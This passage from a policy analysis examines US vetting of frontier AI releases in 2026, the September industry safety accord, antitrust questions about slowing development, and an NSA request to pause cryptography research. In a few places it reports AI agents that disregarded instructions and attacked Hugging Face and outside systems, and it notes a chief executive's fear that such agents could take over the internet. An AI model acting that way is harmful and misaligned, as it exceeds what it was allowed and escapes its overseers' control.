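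If the two models were nearly equal, a policy based only on capability should have treated them alike, but some differences between them could matter. The UK institute judged Mythos the most capable model on cybersecurity tasks, though not dramatically ahead on every test, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic had also announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. Such an announcement invites officials to take an interest, because if something went wrong, they would struggle to explain why they had let access grow.

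Mythos also came first, and officials may have been warier of the first model of its kind than of a similar one soon afterwards. That would be poor policy, since a second model can help attackers as much as the first, but it could explain the difference in treatment without hostility to Anthropic.

Other parts of the government were eager to use Mythos while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, its maker. In April the NSA and NASA began to deploy it, and the White House budget office worked on rules for other agencies, according to news reports that Lin cited. Wiles and Bessent met Amodei that month, weeks after Bessent announced that the Treasury was dropping Anthropic's products. Both sides called the talks productive.

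### Releases from June to November

The two companies' experiences differed again in June, when Anthropic received an order after launching Fable 5 and OpenAI accepted a request before launching GPT-5.6. According to a Politico report cited by Bove, Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, although Anthropic denies refusing to fix the problem.

Other companies seem to have learned from this to keep quiet. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that industry representatives told Politico they hesitated to press the White House about its policy because they feared export controls or another blunt measure in return. If so, some lobbying on releases stopped when companies most needed answers. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, publicly asked for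 a formal process instead of one-off decisions.

Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approach a "vibes-based system" and said it had caused an almost complete moratorium on new releases. He had signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case. His criticism of the missing criteria was fair, but any moratorium was short. Fable 5 returned two days after his remarks appeared in PYMNTS, and GPT-5.6 reached the public on July 9.

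The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in early August, and the companies released stronger models over the following months. OpenAI had submitted Astra, one of its GPT-6 models, for review by September, and its GPT-6.2 models were available in November. Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were available by late October. On November 9, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. xAI had not yet released Grok 4.8 on November 10, when Musk said it was "not as good" as Opus 5.5.

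Customers would have noticed if officials had shut down one of these models, as they did Fable 5, but probably not if officials had asked a company to delay a launch by two weeks or leave a partner off a list. Officials were still clearing early users in mid-September, but companies do not have to disclose that they took part in a review. The quieter autumn could mean that officials interfered less, or that they and the companies settled more disagreements before launch.

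Anthropic's November release is the most informative of the group. The company released its strongest models nine days before the administration asked the D.C. Circuit to keep Anthropic excluded from defence work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first among the models it compared. The Pentagon dispute did not keep Anthropic's best model off the market, though it might have affected the timing or conditions of the release.

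### Open-weight models

Officials have the least control over open models, because nobody can recall published weights. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the June directive could have stopped new downloads from Anthropic's site but not the use of existing copies, and users could have trained the safeguards away. The August framework nevertheless leaves open models unrestricted after release, possibly because they have trailed the best closed models by some months.

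The gap matters because restricting a closed model achieves less once a similar open model exists. Tom's Hardware cites work by AISLE Security in which open-source models detected many of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. Finding a flaw that researchers already know about is easier than searching a large program for new ones or writing a working attack, so this does not show that the open models match Mythos. It does suggest that holding back a closed model gives defenders limited time. If comparable open weights appear six months later, a 30-day government review uses up about a sixth of that time before trusted partners can begin repairs.

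### Three explanations

Officials might have treated companies differently because of politics, because of real differences between models and their safeguards, or because they were still working out the rules. Each explanation accounts for some of the main events.

| Event | Political relations | Capability and safeguards | Unfinished rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer scrutiny of Mythos than of GPT-5.5 | Fits | Fits partly | Does not fit |
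| Pentagon designation of Anthropic | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Directive for Anthropic, request for OpenAI | Fits | Fits partly | Does not fit |
| Restriction of GPT-5.6 | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Release of Fable 5.2 | Does not fit | Fits partly | Fits |

There is plenty of evidence that politics mattered. In October 2025, Sacks complained that Amodei had endorsed Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord", and that Anthropic had hired Biden officials. Trump's February post was openly partisan, and Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. But politics does not explain why officials restricted GPT-5.6 despite the Brockmans' gift to Trump's super PAC, or why agencies adopted Mythos during the Pentagon dispute.

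Treatment differed partly because officials within the administration wanted different things. Hegseth wanted to make an example of Anthropic, Bessent and Wiles wanted to work with it, and Lutnick went from shutting down its models to praising its cooperation. A company's relations with the official who controls a decision may therefore matter more than its standing with the White House. This would also make lobbying more useful, because a company that has lost one department's support can seek it from another.

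Capability better explains which models attracted attention. Officials acted on Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which a source said had "Mythos-like" abilities. Grok 4.8 would have been a less urgent concern if Musk's own assessment was right. But if officials had gone by capability alone, they would not have treated Mythos and GPT-5.5 so differently. Capability also cannot explain the Pentagon designation, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

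A strong model with good filters may be safer than a weaker one without them. Officials may have allowed the release of stronger models in the autumn because the companies had improved their filters and had shown them to government testers earlier. Anthropic promised in June to do both. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to better safeguards or to calmer politics.

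The lack of finished rules helps explain why officials improvised in the spring and early summer. They had no agreed definition of a dangerous model and no procedure for reviewing one, so a phone call or a competitor's warning could have a large effect. Public conflict seems to have declined after the framework was ready, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic and OpenAI got different treatment in June, when both faced the same lack of rules. Hegseth also used two existing statutes for the Pentagon designation, so it did not come from a gap in the law.

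The most plausible explanation combines the three. Capability drew officials' attention to a model, the lack of rules let them choose how to respond, and their distrust of Anthropic made that response harsher. The role of distrust is the weakest part of this explanation, because Anthropic was also the first company to present officials with such a model and the one that reportedly resisted a request.

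By the end of June officials had restricted models from only two companies, which is too few to separate these three causes. Anthropic had poor relations with much of the government, the model that first alarmed officials, and no settled procedure to follow. OpenAI had better relations and a similar model, but it was the second company to be restricted and could see what had just happened to Anthropic. Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order.

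The known cases may also be a biased sample. Officials might have asked Google, Meta or xAI to change a release, and the company might have agreed without the public finding out. The companies with the best relations with the government would then appear to have faced no restrictions, when theirs had just not been made public. A useful comparison would need the date each company submitted a model, the partners it proposed, the ones officials cleared and how long those decisions took. Some of that information is probably in the 28 messages about cleared partners that the government has refused to release.

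## The September 2026 joint commitment and what companies have done under it

Officials spent the spring and summer of 2026 arguing with companies about finished models. In September the heads of several frontier companies agreed that the industry was building new models too quickly, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to help slow the industry down. President Trump refused. Instead, on September 29, he and six companies signed a voluntary safety commitment, whose first deadlines fall at the end of December.

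### The call for a slowdown

OpenAI had already paused part of its training and its work on the Astra model on its own after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to the legal risks of agreeing to slow down. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

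On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was doing a growing share of the work of building the next AI and models might soon improve faster than people could learn to control them. He also cited the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a more capable group of agents that disregarded instructions in the same way could take over the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

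Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to start at once, with desks, badges and laptops for the evaluators, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

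Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Musk doubted that research would slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

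Musk's version would limit restraint to release decisions. That would help against customers who misuse a model, but not against the danger that prompted the essay. According to Holland & Knight, about 95 percent of the Hugging Face agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model.

### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A federal law on joint research can reduce the damages companies pay if they lose a case, but it doesn't make their agreement legal.

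Amodei therefore suggested that the government issue waivers. AI companies took the idea to Congress and federal regulators, and the Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. OpenAI had listed antitrust protection in its lobbying report for the same quarter, so this is one of the few requests that outsiders can trace from a filing to an official response. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

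Whether a waiver would protect the leaders depends on which companies the limits apply to. If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, their competitors would catch up. If the limits also applied to the companies behind them, the leaders could keep their positions while spending less to compete. Customers could lose in both cases, since they would wait longer for better models.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The case may fail, because chief executives can publicly endorse the same idea without making an agreement. It still gives other executives a reason to say less about slowing down.

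### Why Sacks and Trump objected

David Sacks replied on September 13 in a post on X, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they set the pace and could slow down without anyone's permission. They had commercial reasons to be careful, he said, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers prefer predictable models. He accused them of wanting to form a "cartel" and objected to METR as a judge of their competitors, calling it intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff.

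Sacks was right that a company can act alone, as OpenAI had done in July, but it might not keep doing so while its main competitor raced ahead. For example, if slowing down would cost each of two labs $5 billion alone but only $1 billion if both did it, and each valued the added safety at $3 billion, each would slow down only if the other did. Outside evaluators could help without a formal agreement by letting each lab see whether the other was keeping its word.

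According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability works best when a company can pay for the harm it does. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, so the company might be able to pay for damage on the scale Amodei described. But the prospectus also listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no company could compensate people for harm of that kind.

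Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had argued that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. That is hard to guarantee without China's participation. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep their pace while American companies go at half speed, the lead disappears within a year.

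China's reaction did not suggest that it would join, and its state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. But the White House later took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### The four points

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is about a page long. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI. Trump signed the accord, and Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for their companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

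The first three columns of the table draw on the commitment's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and on the dates Reuters reported after administration officials met the companies on December 3.

| Point | What each company promised | Date | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour in training and use, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats; stop models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | Which results count as dangerous |
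| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | December 31, 2026 | Whether the team can stop a launch |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent body assess the controls | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | Which auditor, and what it may see |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 | Who sits on it, and whether it can stop a launch |

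The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Such meetings resemble part of what Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for, though the commitment does not limit the pace of development. Signing a document with the president does not change antitrust law, so the companies still have to be careful about what they discuss.

### What the commitment changes about a release

The commitment covers models during training, so the Hugging Face agents would have fallen under its first point. But none of the four points requires a company to pass a check before releasing a model. If an auditor found in March that a company's monitoring missed one type of cyberattack, the company could release a new model in April, repair the monitoring in May and still claim to have kept the commitment.

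Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not set up a common auditor or choose a single testing method. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* considers this a strength, arguing that companies can pick specialists who understand the technology and that the country avoids the drawbacks of government licensing. But a company can also pick a lenient auditor, the same risk as under Dean Ball's proposal for private certifiers. A company could reduce suspicion that it had done so by publishing the auditor's reports, but the four points do not require it to.

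The signatories promised to "empower" their internal teams without defining the term, but such a team is useful only if executives listen to it. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger but lacked the power to make the company wait.

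Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Cato Institute raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise. A case would be easier to make against a company that never hired an auditor than against one with weak controls, because nobody has defined "robust" controls. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the commission.

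The companies received no promise in return. The Cato Institute complains that the text does not explain when the government may intervene in the market or with what tools. A company that meets all four points could still receive an export-control directive like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

Amodei told reporters that the commitment was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used much the same words. Basu reports that Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, with the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with both views, since it acknowledges that laws might one day require these steps. The commitment also gave Trump, who opposes new AI legislation, an answer to public worry about AI five weeks before the midterms.

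The commitment gave the companies little of what Amodei had asked for. It includes an outside auditor, a weaker version of the evaluators with employee-like access that he wanted, but no slowdown or waiver. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what they committed to.

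### The first deadlines

None of the dates set on December 3 had passed by December 5, so it is too early to judge whether the companies have complied. The companies kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5.2 six weeks after signing.

In their January reviews, the board committees will rely mainly on what the companies' own staff tell them. An auditor hired at the end of December will have had at most a month to work by then, and the minimum standards are due by the same day as the committees' meetings. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to announce their process for internal controls, so outsiders should be able to check in January whether they have done so. It will take longer to find out whether the controls work, and the answer may never become public.

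Anthropic has gone beyond the timetable on embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them. He also proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Such a law would make competitors bear the same costs as Anthropic, but it would also make Anthropic's own promises harder to drop.

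### What companies did after the 2023 commitments

The Biden White House obtained similar promises in July 2023. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments, and nine more joined over the following year. The commitments included internal and external security testing before release, protection of model weights and public reports on what the models could do. Of the six companies that signed in 2026, only xAI's owner had not joined the 2023 commitments.

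Jennifer Wang and her co-authors scored the 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke each commitment into criteria and looked for public evidence that a company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

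These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well but score zero because it said nothing about its security to avoid helping thieves. The study also didn't compare these companies with ones that made no promises, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed. It found that two years after the first companies signed, outsiders could not confirm roughly half of what the companies had promised.

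FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a 2024 review by *MIT Technology Review* that found a similar split. Companies had made progress on testing models for weaknesses by attacking them, on cybersecurity and on watermarks for AI-generated content, but had done less to report their systems' capabilities publicly and to let outsiders report problems. FedScoop adds that companies might have done some of the work without the pledge. When it asked the 16 companies after the 2024 election whether they would keep their promises, only some said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

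The 2023 promises may have had their greatest effect on later arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed federal testing agreements a year after promising external tests, and those agreements grew into the system that officials used in 2026. A promise that a government body helped carry out seems to have lasted better than one that relied on companies' own reports. The 2026 commitment has the advantage of firm dates, but it leaves most of the checking to the companies.

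Based on this record, the signatories will probably have their teams, auditors and committees in place roughly on time, because these are easy to arrange and announce. There will probably be much less public evidence of what the auditors find, or of companies delaying launches as a result.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 officials faced the danger that a company might publish what its model had discovered, a possibility the joint commitment does not mention. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. On December 2 the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to newer encryption that is designed to withstand quantum computers and is not affected by the findings.

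The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to halt their cryptography research and leave any follow-up to small teams in close contact with the agency. *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), on Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes other outlets' work, summarises that report and a later one by Axios. Axios also names Google, to a lesser extent, and reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China might steal the work.

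It is not clear who complied, according to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish summary of the Axios report. In their joint statement of December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned neither a request nor a pause. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They defended the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that other countries' labs could find the same weaknesses.

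Withholding a paper achieves little if the company then sells a model that can rediscover its contents. The companies therefore promised stronger safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. This part of the statement affects releases most. The safeguards could also hinder cryptographers, who establish that a system is safe by trying to break it, because a filter may not be able to distinguish their requests from those of criminals.

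The NSA also has mixed interests, because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, suspects that AI will expose weaknesses that the agency planted. There is a precedent for this suspicion, because in 2014 a federal standards body withdrew its recommendation of a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents pointed to a deliberate flaw. In this case, though, the agency publicly urged a move away from the vulnerable encryption, which would be odd if it wanted to protect a secret weakness. But its advice went to the operators of American national security systems, so it might still hope to exploit the weakness elsewhere.

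Axios' report is also relevant to the quieter releases of the autumn. It says that the NSA examines unreleased models much more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, the White House was misleading the public in the summer when it said that companies alone decide when to release a model. But the claim is second-hand here, and without the models' names outsiders cannot tell whether a rejected model stayed in the lab or came out a few weeks later with better safeguards.
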